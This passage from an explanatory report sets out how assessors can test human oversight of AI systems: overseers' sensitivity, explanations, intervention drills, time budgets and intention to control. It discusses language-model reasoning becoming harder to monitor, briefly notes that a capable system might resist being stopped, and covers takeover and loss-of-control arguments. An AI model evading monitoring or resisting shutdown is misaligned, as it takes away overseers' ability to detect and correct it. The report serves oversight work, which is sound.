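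Small tests estimate d′ imprecisely. With 100 wrong and 900 correct drafts, the 95% confidence interval for d′ in the example runs from about 1.3 to 1.8. With 20 wrong and 180 correct drafts and the same rates, it runs from about 0.9 to 2.1. The calculation also assumes two equally wide bell curves. The assessor can check this assumption by asking the clerk to rate how suspicious each draft looks and repeating the calculation with several thresholds.

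### Do explanations help people find errors?

When customers cannot spot the software's mistakes, its supplier may offer to add an explanation to every output. Recent experiments suggest that explanations often make little difference to how well people judge, and sometimes make them more willing to follow wrong advice.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran a pre-registered experiment with 320 people. Each participant made 20 predictions, either about whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. All participants saw a table of facts about the person, along with a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Some saw only these, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

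The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44, partial eta squared 0.009). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The explanations did affect how often people followed the model (p = 0.03, partial eta squared 0.03), mainly because people who read neutral explanations followed it more often than those who saw only the prediction. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. One possible reason the explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy is that participants already had the facts in the table, so the explanations gave them little new to check.

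*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports another null result. When the AI's prediction was wrong, participants decided correctly 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04% after they saw the explanation. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

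Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured sensitivity and criterion directly. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with working alone, recommendations without explanations lowered the criterion by 0.19 and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change the criterion but took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation without an explanation.

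The signal in this experiment was a theme in a word puzzle, whereas an overseer looks for errors by the AI system, so the numbers do not transfer directly to the clerk. The experiment still shows that an interface can change how much evidence people demand without much changing their ability to judge. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion.

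Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge the AI's answers themselves, which is closer to an overseer's job. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which most could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25, and each saw a different kind of explanation. The last column applies the formula for d′ to the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report:

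| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| A summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this. The one-sided argument did raise acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points. But the full written reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and raised acceptance of right ones by almost 15 points, which gives it the highest d′ in the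 table. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the standard error of the difference between two d′ values is about 0.26, and even the largest gap in the table, 0.42, could be due to chance. The two-sided explanation is promising because only it clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but it needs a larger trial.

None of these experiments tested trained overseers doing their own jobs. An explanation may help more when it contains a fact that the overseer doesn't already know and can verify. If the screen showed that the software had counted a one-off payment as monthly income, the clerk could check this against the bank statement.

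### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that the EU's AI Act uses the term for excessive trust in AI outputs. Proving automation bias requires showing that other evidence was available and contradicted the output, so a high rate of agreement, like that of the bank that followed SCHUFA's scores, is not enough.

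The assessor can look for automation bias by hiding the software's decision. Suppose one clerk, without seeing the software's drafts, decides 100 claims that the software got wrong and gets 60 right. Another clerk with the same training decides the same claims with the drafts on the screen and gets 40 right. The screen held enough information for 60 correct decisions, so the difference points to automation bias, although the assessor would need to test more clerks to rule out ordinary variation between people. The office could then have clerks record their own view before the draft appears, since more information would not be the obvious remedy.

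Training overseers and displaying confidence scores are also common remedies, but Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the benefits appear inconsistent. A confidence score can only improve sensitivity if it tends to be lower for wrong outputs. If the software shows 95% confidence for nearly every draft, the score doesn't help the clerk choose which ones to return.

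### Explanations that persuade without being accurate

Overseers' opinions of whether an explanation is helpful are weak evidence that it helps them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full written reasoning in only 56.5%, although the written reasoning came from the model's own work on the problem and another model wrote the arguments afterwards. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the written reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

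People may also judge an explanation by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that participants' trust in a model's reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning contained errors. They had the most trouble noticing missing steps. This is a particular risk for an overseer, because a refusal can look well argued even if it omits the one circumstance that would have changed the decision.

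Some evidence is encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants followed an AI system's advice much more often when it was correct. They reported using its explanations in 55.5% of cases when it was correct and 48.1% when it was not. One participant described spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. These results do not establish that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad, because correct advice may have looked more plausible on its own.

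In the transparency test, the wrong outputs should come with the explanations the system itself produces for them. If the assessor writes clumsy explanations for the wrong drafts, the clerk will find the errors too easily. Running the test once with the explanations and once without shows whether they raise the clerk's sensitivity or only make the clerk more willing to approve.

### Systems too complex or too fast to follow

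A fraud-detection system may score thousands of payments per second, so a person watching the scores has no useful access to individual decisions. The controlling subject may still be able to see how the system performs over a day. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data collected over days or weeks to prevent future harm. Some faults are visible only in such data, such as when a system blocks one customer group's payments more often than another's.

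The assessor should test transparency at the level where the controlling subject makes decisions. For example, the assessor could give a bank's fraud manager daily summaries of the fraud-detection system from 50 normal days and 50 days with a known fault, and ask which days called for intervention. A good result would show that the system is transparent enough for the manager to decide when to adjust or suspend it, but not necessarily to stop a particular payment before the money leaves.

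Complexity causes a different problem when nobody can tell which outputs are wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that organisations often introduce AI systems to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to oversee them. If a system predicts which patients will develop a disease in ten years, an assessor can test the overseer on old cases whose outcome is known. If a system proposes a design for a new kind of reactor, there may be no such cases. Without an independent way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, the assessor cannot calculate a hit rate and should record the result as "untested". Close agreement between the experts and the system would not solve this, since both might be wrong.

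### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. These steps may not show an overseer how the model reached its decision. Palod and colleagues cite research finding that models do not always follow their written reasoning, and that whether the reasoning is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the original text. The reader of a summary depends both on the summary matching the written reasoning and on that reasoning matching what produced the answer.

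Written reasoning can still be useful if it contains signs of trouble. Its monitorability is the degree to which a person or program can use it to detect unwanted behaviour. As in the clerk's test, the assessor collects runs in which the model is known to have done something unwanted and runs in which it has not, then measures how well the overseer distinguishes them with and without the chain of thought. If the text raises d′, it is useful to the overseer even though it doesn't fully describe what happened inside the model. A passage that openly describes a forbidden action is a good reason to intervene, but its absence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

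A good result may not hold for later versions of a model. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Someone who looks only at the number of alerts could mistake such a decline for better behaviour. Suppose an overseer catches 80 of every 100 unwanted runs by one model but only 40 of every 100 by its successor. If both models misbehave equally often, the number of alerts for real misbehaviour halves while missed cases triple from 20 to 60. The assessor should therefore record which version of the model the test covered, and repeat the test with new known cases whenever the developer replaces or retrains the model.

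### Whether control requires understanding

Liu and Xu hold that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system makes its decisions. *You should not control what you do not understand* (2020) makes the related argument that giving users the power to adjust an AI model may be dangerous if they do not properly understand how it works.

One can reply that predicting the system's behaviour is enough. Most drivers could not explain how their brakes work, but they know how far the car will travel after they press the pedal. Similarly, if the benefits office knows from its records that the software wrongly refuses 30% of claims from people with two jobs, it can send such claims to its staff without knowing which of the model's numbers cause the errors. The office therefore passes the transparency test for this decision, even though it does not understand the software.

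The reply works as long as the system and its surroundings stay as they were when the office collected its records. Suppose the ministry introduces a new benefit for people who care for relatives. The office has no record of how the software treats such claims and can't work it out from the 30% figure. Someone who knew that the software counts every regular payment as income could predict that it will count the new benefit too, and warn the office before the first refusal. Understanding is valuable here because it helps people predict cases that nobody has seen yet.

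How much the controlling subject needs to know also depends on how it plans to intervene. To take claims away from the software, the office only has to predict what the software will do if left alone. To change the software, the supplier has to predict what it will do after the change, including on claims it now handles well. That usually takes more knowledge of how the software works, although the supplier can manage with somewhat less if it first tests the change on old claims.

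Control doesn't always require understanding, but past reliability is not an adequate substitute when conditions change. The assessor can test the effect of such a change by including some outputs from unfamiliar conditions, such as claims under a rule that has just come into force. If the overseer's sensitivity is 1.5 on familiar claims and close to 0 on the new ones, the assessor should find the system transparent only for the familiar ones.

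## Testing the ability to intervene

A clerk who can spot every wrong draft still does not control the benefits software if nothing changes when the clerk objects. Actual control, the third of the four conditions, has three requirements:

1. The controlling subject has a means of intervening, such as a button, a setting or a telephone number that somebody answers.
2. It has the authority to use that means without waiting for permission.
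3. The intervention changes what the system does, and does so in time.

The means to intervene, the authority to do so and an effect on the outcome can each be missing while the other two are present. If the software drafts decisions on claims all week but the clerk's reject button works only during office hours, the clerk has no means of intervening on a Sunday. A cap of 20 returned drafts a day limits the clerk's authority, because the clerk may not return a 21st even though the button still works. Returning a draft has no effect if the same software then refuses the claim again.

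A manual that describes the stop button is weak evidence that the button works, so the assessor should run a drill. On an ordinary working day, the assessor gives a signal, the overseer intervenes, and the assessor measures whether and when the system's behaviour changes. The overseer knows beforehand what the signal means and has instructions to act on it, so a failure is unlikely to come from poor information or unwillingness, which need separate tests.

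A drill cannot fully test authority, since everyone has permission to take part. Records of past interventions are more useful. If the last clerk who halted the software had to justify doing so to three managers, and nobody has halted it since, the clerks' authority may be only formal.

### Six ways to intervene

| Intervention | Example from the benefits office | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
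| Approve | No refusal goes out until the clerk confirms it | A system that waits, and enough staff to answer it | A delay for every case, including the correct ones |
| Correct | The clerk changes a refusal to a payment | A way to enter a result that the software cannot overwrite | The time it takes to work out the right result |
| Limit | The office bars the software from refusing self-employed claimants | Permission settings that the office can change | More work for the staff |
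| Take over | Clerks decide claims by hand during a fault | Trained staff who know the state of each claim | Slower decisions, and errors during the handover |
| Stop | The office halts all processing | A command that always gets through, and a safe state to stop in | The loss of every service that depends on the software |
| Undo | The office cancels a refusal and pays the arrears | A record of what the software did, and a reversible harm | Repairs, and whatever the claimant suffered in the meantime |

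An organisation may describe very different arrangements as "human review". *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a scale of ten levels of automation by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. At level 5, the computer acts only if a human approves. At level 6, it informs the human in plenty of time to stop it, and at level 7 it does the whole job and then reports what it did. Sheridan later described the scale as a rudimentary idea and not a guideline, but it is still useful for comparing what happens when a computer decides to refuse a claim while the clerk responsible for reviewing it is away. At level 5, the claim waits until the clerk returns. At level 6, the refusal goes out because nobody stops it. At level 7, it would go out even if the clerk were there, and the clerk could only undo it afterwards.

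The assessor should check what state the system is in after it stops, because stopping can itself cause harm. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a person telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" A car that takes orders literally stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, while one with some common sense stops at the first safe opportunity. A car stopped in the middle of a highway does not meet the ISO/IEC definition of a safe state, which is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Similarly, if the benefits software halts halfway through a batch, it may have recorded payments that it never sent.

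How much effort or disruption an intervention involves affects whether people use it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* describes truck drivers who switch off their brake assistant because it brakes unnecessarily when cars join the highway in front of them. Some forget to switch it on again. A button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time would avoid this. When an emergency stop means a long restart, people tend to let a faulty process run and work around it.

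The same chapter ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they require, from a simple pause to changes that affect several connected processes. The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan their actions, and no experiments support it. Still, it is plausible that a clerk in a hurry would find it easier to pause the system than to set a new threshold and predict its effects. The chapter also treats interventions as temporary. If clerks correct the same error every day, somebody should change the software permanently.

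### Handing over control

Taking over is the intervention that depends most on a good handover. ISO/IEC's specification defines the span of control as the set of control points, such as switches and software functions, that serves a particular purpose. In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement), possibly with a confirmation.

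Suppose a monitoring program can pause the office's payments and hands this power to the clerk when it detects something it cannot classify. If the program releases the pause function before the clerk has taken it over, nobody can pause payments in the meantime. If both hold it at once, the program may immediately pause payments that the clerk has just resumed. If the clerk can control new claims but not payments already in the queue, the span of control is too narrow to prevent a wrong payment in that queue.

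ISO/IEC note that uncertainty during a transfer can arise in both the AI system and the external agent, and they count uncertain states as unsafe. They also count time, energy, materials and side effects as part of the cost of control. The assessor should therefore time the whole transfer, up to the new controller's first correct intervention. Timing only until the clerk presses "take over" would leave out the time the clerk then needs to understand the situation.

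That period can be long. Tsamados and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which an operator who has little awareness of the situation is slow to identify a fault or cannot respond to it properly. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447, in which the operators could not find the cause of the failure or work out how to resolve it. Operators who rarely do the task also lose their skill at it. Organisations may respond by automating more of the work, which leaves the operators with even less practice.

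A drill can reveal this if it continues after the handover. The assessor could ask the clerk to decide ten claims by hand and compare the results with those of an experienced adjudicator. A clerk who takes over in five seconds but gets six of the ten wrong has not restored control of the decisions.

### The time budget

Suppose the benefits office lets the software send payments, and a fault makes it send one to the wrong account. The first sign is a changed account number. Thirty seconds later the bank completes the transfer, and the office cannot get the money back. The time budget runs from the first sign of a fault until nobody can prevent the harm, so here it is 30 seconds.

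| Step | Time needed | Time since the first sign |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring program alerts the clerk | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| The clerk reads the alert and the claim | 25 seconds | 35 seconds |
| The clerk presses "stop" | 2 seconds | 37 seconds |
| The software halts | 5 seconds | 42 seconds |

The clerk needs 42 seconds to intervene, but the money leaves after 30. Although the clerk has a working button and full authority to press it, the clerk does not control these payments, because the money leaves while the clerk is still reading. A better button would not help, since the alert and the reading alone take 35 seconds.

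If a clearer screen cut the reading time to 11 seconds, the average total would fall to 28 seconds, which is within the budget. But some alerts take longer than others. If the totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about 31% of interventions would still come too late. The assessor should therefore record how often the intervention meets the deadline as well as its average duration.

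Holding irreversible actions for approval changes the result more reliably. The software prepares the transfer, but the payment system sends nothing until the clerk approves it. The clerk still needs 37 seconds to receive the alert, read it and reject the payment, but the money stays in the office's account throughout. The hold has to be in the payment system because a fault in the software could disable a hold built into the software.

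Holding a payment until somebody approves it works because a short wait usually does little harm. But a car about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for somebody to approve the braking. In such cases people have to exercise control earlier, by deciding where the car may drive and how fast.

RAPS, a society for people who work in regulatory affairs, distinguishes supervisory control from no control in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on medical devices. In both cases, the AI system senses, decides and acts on its own, but only under supervisory control can the user intervene in time. A human who intervenes while a fast and precise robot is performing eye surgery may make things worse, so the chapter doesn't conclude that every device should allow real-time intervention. It recommends continuous oversight and periodic reviews of patient outcomes. The hospital can then decide whether to keep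 using the robot, but nobody controls the blade's individual movements.

### Workload

A hold gives the clerk more time for each payment only if there are few enough payments. With 600 cases in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 48 seconds for each, without any breaks. If reading a case takes 25 seconds and pressing a button takes 2, all 600 take four and a half hours, so the work seems to fit in the day.

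If some payments need four minutes because the clerk has to telephone the claimant, however, the clerk has time for only 59 of them a day, or about one in ten. If there are more, the clerk has to leave work unfinished or approve payments without checking them properly.

Cases also don't arrive evenly. If 150 arrive within an hour, the clerk can deal with 133, and the last of the remaining 17 waits more than seven minutes. This only delays the claimant's money if the payment is on hold, but without a hold, the 30-second limit passes long before the clerk opens the alert.

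The office could hold only payments to accounts that have recently changed. If these make up 3% of the total, the clerk has 18 payments a day to check, which takes about eight minutes. But the office then controls only the faults in the payments it holds. The assessor should test the selection rule with known errors, including payments that went wrong without any change of account, and run the drill at the busiest time of the month.

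### How car engineers measure controllability

Car engineers have a scale for how well people can intervene. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, rates hazardous events by severity, by exposure (how likely the driving situation is) and by controllability. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the controllability rating estimates the probability that a driver can avoid the harm by reacting in time. There are four classes:

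| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult or impossible to control | Fewer than 90% |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the driver as average, with standard training and in suitable condition. The controllability rating affects how carefully the manufacturer has to build the car. An event with the highest severity, the highest exposure and class C3 falls under ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's safety levels. If engineers rate the same event C2, the less strict ASIL C applies. Overestimating drivers therefore leads to weaker requirements for the electronics.

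Engineers can find the right class by putting ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a test track, triggering the fault, and counting how many avoid the crash. Suppose all 20 drivers in a trial succeed. If the true success rate were 85% and the drivers' results were independent, this would happen with probability 0.85²⁰, or about 0.039. That is below 5%, so the engineers can claim a rate above 85% with 95% confidence.

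Twenty successes in 20 attempts are not enough to claim a success rate of 90%, because a car with a success rate of exactly 90% would achieve this result about one time in eight (0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12). An industry code of practice nevertheless accepts this result as sufficient for class C2.

To find how many trials a claim needs, set pⁿ ≤ 0.05 and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

| Success rate to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
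|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to demonstrate a 90% success rate from 29 to 46. Even a system with a true success rate of 99% has about a 25% chance of failing at least once in 29 trials. Testing for class C1 requires so many drivers that engineers often rely on expert judgment to decide between C1 and C2.

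The same calculation applies to drills in the benefits office. If the clerks stop a wrong payment in time in all 29 drills, the assessor can report with 95% confidence that they succeed more than 90% of the time under drill conditions. This holds only if the drills are independent. If one clerk presses the same button 29 times in an afternoon, the assessor learns little about how the night shift would perform.

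### What such trials cannot show

The formula assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people who will have to intervene, which is often untrue. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study of partially automated driving, had 24 participants aged 23 to 36, all from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. The paper acknowledges that this limits how far its results generalise. Recruiting more people from the same group would make the estimate more precise for that group but would provide little evidence about drivers in their seventies.

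A short trial also cannot reproduce years of uneventful use. RAPS give the example of a partially automated car that drives 100,000 kilometres before it has an accident. By then the driver may trust it too much to pay attention and take back control in time. Trial participants who have driven the car for half an hour and suspect something is about to happen will probably react faster.

A self-driving car may have no driver whose ability to intervene can be tested. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the controllability rating can generally be expected to rise to C3 from automation level 3, at which the car drives itself under some conditions, because the person in the car may be blind or have no training as a driver.

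For driverless cars, Shinde and colleagues propose measuring whether the car itself can switch to a backup system and reach a low-risk state, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder, within the fault-tolerant time interval. This interval resembles the time budget but starts with the fault rather than its first sign. Engineers would record how long the car takes to detect the fault, to start the backup and to reach the low-risk state. They would have to report the success rate with its lower confidence bound, the number of trials, the conditions and what counted as a failure, because the rate alone would not count as evidence.

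The proposal includes comparing what the designers claim with what the car achieves, on a scale from T0 (best) to T3 (worst). A car designed for T0 may reach only T2 on a road with a blocked shoulder. Shinde and colleagues would treat a gap of two classes as invalidating the claim for those conditions, unless somebody changes the design or keeps the car off such roads. The benefits office could make the same comparison. If the supplier promises a halt within 5 seconds and the software takes 40 seconds at the end of the month, the office should use 40 seconds in its time budget for that period.

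### When nobody can afford to press the button

A stop button may work perfectly and still be unusable because stopping the system would do too much harm. Suppose a clerk at a benefits office handles 600 cases a day with the software but only 24 without it, at 20 minutes each. The office would then need 25 clerks without the software to match one clerk who uses it. If it has already dismissed those clerks, stopping the software would leave thousands of people without their benefits.

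Yampolskiy quotes an extreme version of this worry from the manifesto of the American terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, who wrote that people might come to depend on machines so much that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Much milder dependence is enough to make a stop button useless against ordinary faults. If a shutdown costs the office €2 million a day and a fault costs claimants €100,000 a day, the office may reasonably leave the software running. It can still stop the software, but has reason to do so only when a fault would do more harm than the shutdown.

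The assessor should find out how long the organisation can manage without the system and what that would cost. The best evidence is a rehearsal in which the organisation works without the system for a day. An organisation that fails can train reserve staff, keep an older system ready or divide the system into parts that it can stop separately. For example, if an office that handles claims can halt refusals while payments continue, most claimants will not notice.

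Dependence is worse when many organisations share a system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. A reserve of temporary workers that would be enough for one office may then fail because fifty offices need the same people in the same week. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that delegation does not by itself mean a permanent loss of control, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The assessor can check whether a replacement option is real by asking who would supply the replacement and when.

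### Copies and groups of agents

Stopping one copy of a system has no effect on copies that run elsewhere. The assessor should list the copies that the controlling subject can reach and apply the test result only to those. The list should include backups and any program that restarts the system automatically, because these can bring a stopped copy back into operation.

Controlling what the copies need is sometimes easier than controlling the copies themselves. If every copy of the benefits software has to send payments through the office's payment system, the office can block those payments there, even from copies it doesn't know about. This prevents only harm done through the payment system, so a copy on somebody else's computer could still write fraudulent letters.

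Overseeing and stopping agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own, becomes harder as their number grows. If 1,000 agents each produce one case an hour that needs 48 seconds of human attention, the organisation needs 14 overseers. If an overseer stops the agents one at a time and needs 2 seconds for each, the last agent keeps working for another 33 minutes. The organisation therefore needs a command that stops the whole group, and the drill should run until the last agent has halted. Even a command that reaches each agent with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, has only about a 37% chance of reaching all 1,000.

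### Rare faults and resistance

Some faults are too rare or too dangerous to reproduce, and assessors cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. Nor will anyone run 29,956 trials with human overseers to show that they succeed 99.99% of the time. The assessor can still time each step of the intervention separately and simulate the faults that people have foreseen. When reporting the result, the assessor should name those faults and make no claims about others.

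Some interventions depend less on knowing the fault in advance. A rule that checks for changed account numbers works against only one kind of fault, but a hold on all large payments works whether the cause is a programming error, a stolen password or something nobody has imagined, as long as the harm requires a large payment.

Drills may also mislead if a system resists attempts to stop it. A capable system with a goal might resist because it needs to keep running to reach that goal, although Sienicki and Sienicki note that not every capable system must behave this way.

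### Whether anyone can fully control advanced AI

Yampolskiy argues that no test could establish full control over advanced AI, because full control is impossible. He distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a person ordering an AI to stop the car. Under explicit control, the AI stops the car immediately, and under implicit control, it stops where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the person wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it believes the person would benefit from a workout. He claims that none of the four can guarantee both safety and human control.

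He argues against explicit control with a paradox. If a system receives the order "Disobey!", obeying requires it to disobey, and disobeying means it has not followed the order, so it fails to carry out an order either way. His argument against delegated control is that a superintelligent adviser would be useful only if its values were better than ours and therefore different. It would then have to impose those values on people or replace them with people who shared them. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and he holds that each gives up some safety for some control.

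The paradox proves only that no system can carry out every order a person could put into words, which is also true of a human employee. A benefits office needs a button that halts payments, not software that obeys every sentence, and nobody can use that button to give the paradoxical order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy also quotes an argument from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A regulator that reacts to errors depends on them for information. If it were completely successful, the error would always be zero and the regulator would lose that information, so perfect regulation of this kind is impossible. Yet a thermostat works this way, and it keeps an office close enough to the chosen temperature for the people inside.

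Claims about control do not have to cover everything a system might do. An assessor can show that, under stated conditions, the office stops wrong payments within 30 seconds in at least 90% of cases, and a proof that complete control is impossible does not contradict this. Yampolskiy himself accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable. He also allows that people could give up some of a system's capability for some control, and that the result might be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. In his paper he concentrates on the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work.

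The reply is weaker for the systems that worry him most, because a demonstration of partial control covers a list of behaviours, and a more capable system can do more things that are not on the list. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the stakes. With a 99% success rate for each intervention, the chance of at least one failure in 100 interventions is about 63%. A benefits office can accept that if each failure means one wrong payment that it can correct later. If a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, 99% is far too low, and people would have to prevent the situation from arising, for example by not giving the system the access it would need to cause the harm.

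## Testing the intention to control

A clerk may notice that a draft is wrong, have a working button for sending it back, and approve it anyway. The tests of transparency and actual control would not reveal this, because in the first the assessor asks the clerk to look for errors, and in the second the assessor signals the clerk to intervene. To test the intention to control, the assessor has to find out what the controlling subject does without being asked.

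The intention to control is a settled purpose to watch the system and intervene when necessary. A person can also have this intention without the ability to carry it out. For example, a clerk might want to correct every error but be allowed to return only 20 drafts a day.

Intending to control an AI system requires more than hoping that things go well. A manager may sincerely hope that the software makes few mistakes but have no plan for finding them. Intending to find them means having decided at least who will look, how often, and what happens if there are too many.

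A decision to leave the system alone is harder to classify. Suppose two supervisors let the software pay simple claims without review. The first checked 500 of these payments, found two errors, and will repeat the check in three months. The second has never looked. On most days both do nothing. But the first supervisor still intends to control the payments, because he or she can say what result would end the arrangement and will find out if it occurs.

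### Fitting intentions and self-control

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues derive a similar condition from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. To reduce risk reliably, an overseer must have an available action that averts the risk (causal power), know that the risk is imminent and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to decide on that action and carry it out (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). They call an overseer effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

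Causal power and epistemic access correspond roughly to actual control and transparency. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has both, along with self-control, is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An overseer who knew about a wrongful refusal and could have prevented it is therefore responsible for it, even if they did not care. This overseer lacks fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues find little in the EU's AI Act that directly corresponds to such intentions, because the Act is concerned with what people do.

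"Fitting" means suited to the role. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person watches the system and intervenes in it, and so intends to control it, but the oversight is ineffective because it creates the risk it should reduce. An assessor who finds an intention to control should therefore also record what the party wants to achieve through that control.

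A lack of self-control can look like a lack of will. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. Similarly, a clerk may firmly intend to read every draft but lose concentration after two hours. This failure belongs under actual control, because the clerk cannot intervene under real working conditions. Shorter shifts or more varied work might help, but reminding the clerk of their duty would not.

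If a reliable system causes no trouble for months, people may check it less and less, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues think this could be either a problem of self-control or a change in the person's intentions. It may also begin as the first and become the second. For example, a clerk might skim at first because their attention slips, and later plan the day around skimming.

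### Evidence of an intention

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so the assessor has to infer it from other evidence. Written duties are the easiest evidence to collect. It is better if a duty names a person, a threshold and a deadline, because the assessor can later check whether that person acted. "Staff will take appropriate action" commits nobody to anything, whereas an office could write that the head of claims will suspend automatic refusals within a day if more than 3% of a monthly sample are wrong.

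The budget shows whether the office has allocated staff time to these duties. If a thorough review takes six minutes, reviewing 400 drafts takes 40 hours, a full day's work for five clerks. An office that employs one clerk for this cannot seriously intend a thorough review of every draft, even if its manual requires one. It might still intend to review a fifth of them, and the assessor should ask how it chooses which.

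Rewards and penalties can work against the written duties. Suppose that approving a draft takes one click, while returning it requires a ten-minute report. Twenty returns a day would take the clerk 200 minutes, over 40% of the working day. Sterz and colleagues point out that having to explain themselves may make overseers more attentive, but that overseers who must report every override may let an output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it. The office could reduce this problem by also requiring reports on a random sample of approvals.

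A person may also have two duties that conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to prevent unfairness in an AI hiring system and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who appear less suitable, the manager cannot fulfil both duties. The assessor should find out which duty affects the manager's pay or promotion.

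Behaviour is stronger evidence of intention than documents are. Unlike in a drill for actual control, the assessor introduces a realistic fault without warning on an ordinary day, using test claims so that nobody loses money. Records of past interventions are even stronger evidence, if there was ever a reason to intervene. If the error rate passed 3% in five different months and the office suspended refusals in four of them, the office probably intends to follow its rule. If the rate never passed 3%, the absence of suspensions is not evidence either way.

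### What an override rate leaves open

Organisations often cite their override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change, as a sign that people are in control. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs were wrong. Three offices with 2,000 drafts each illustrate this:

| Office | Wrong drafts | Overrides | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions that go out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
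| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 8 | 8 | 92 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 5 | 190 |

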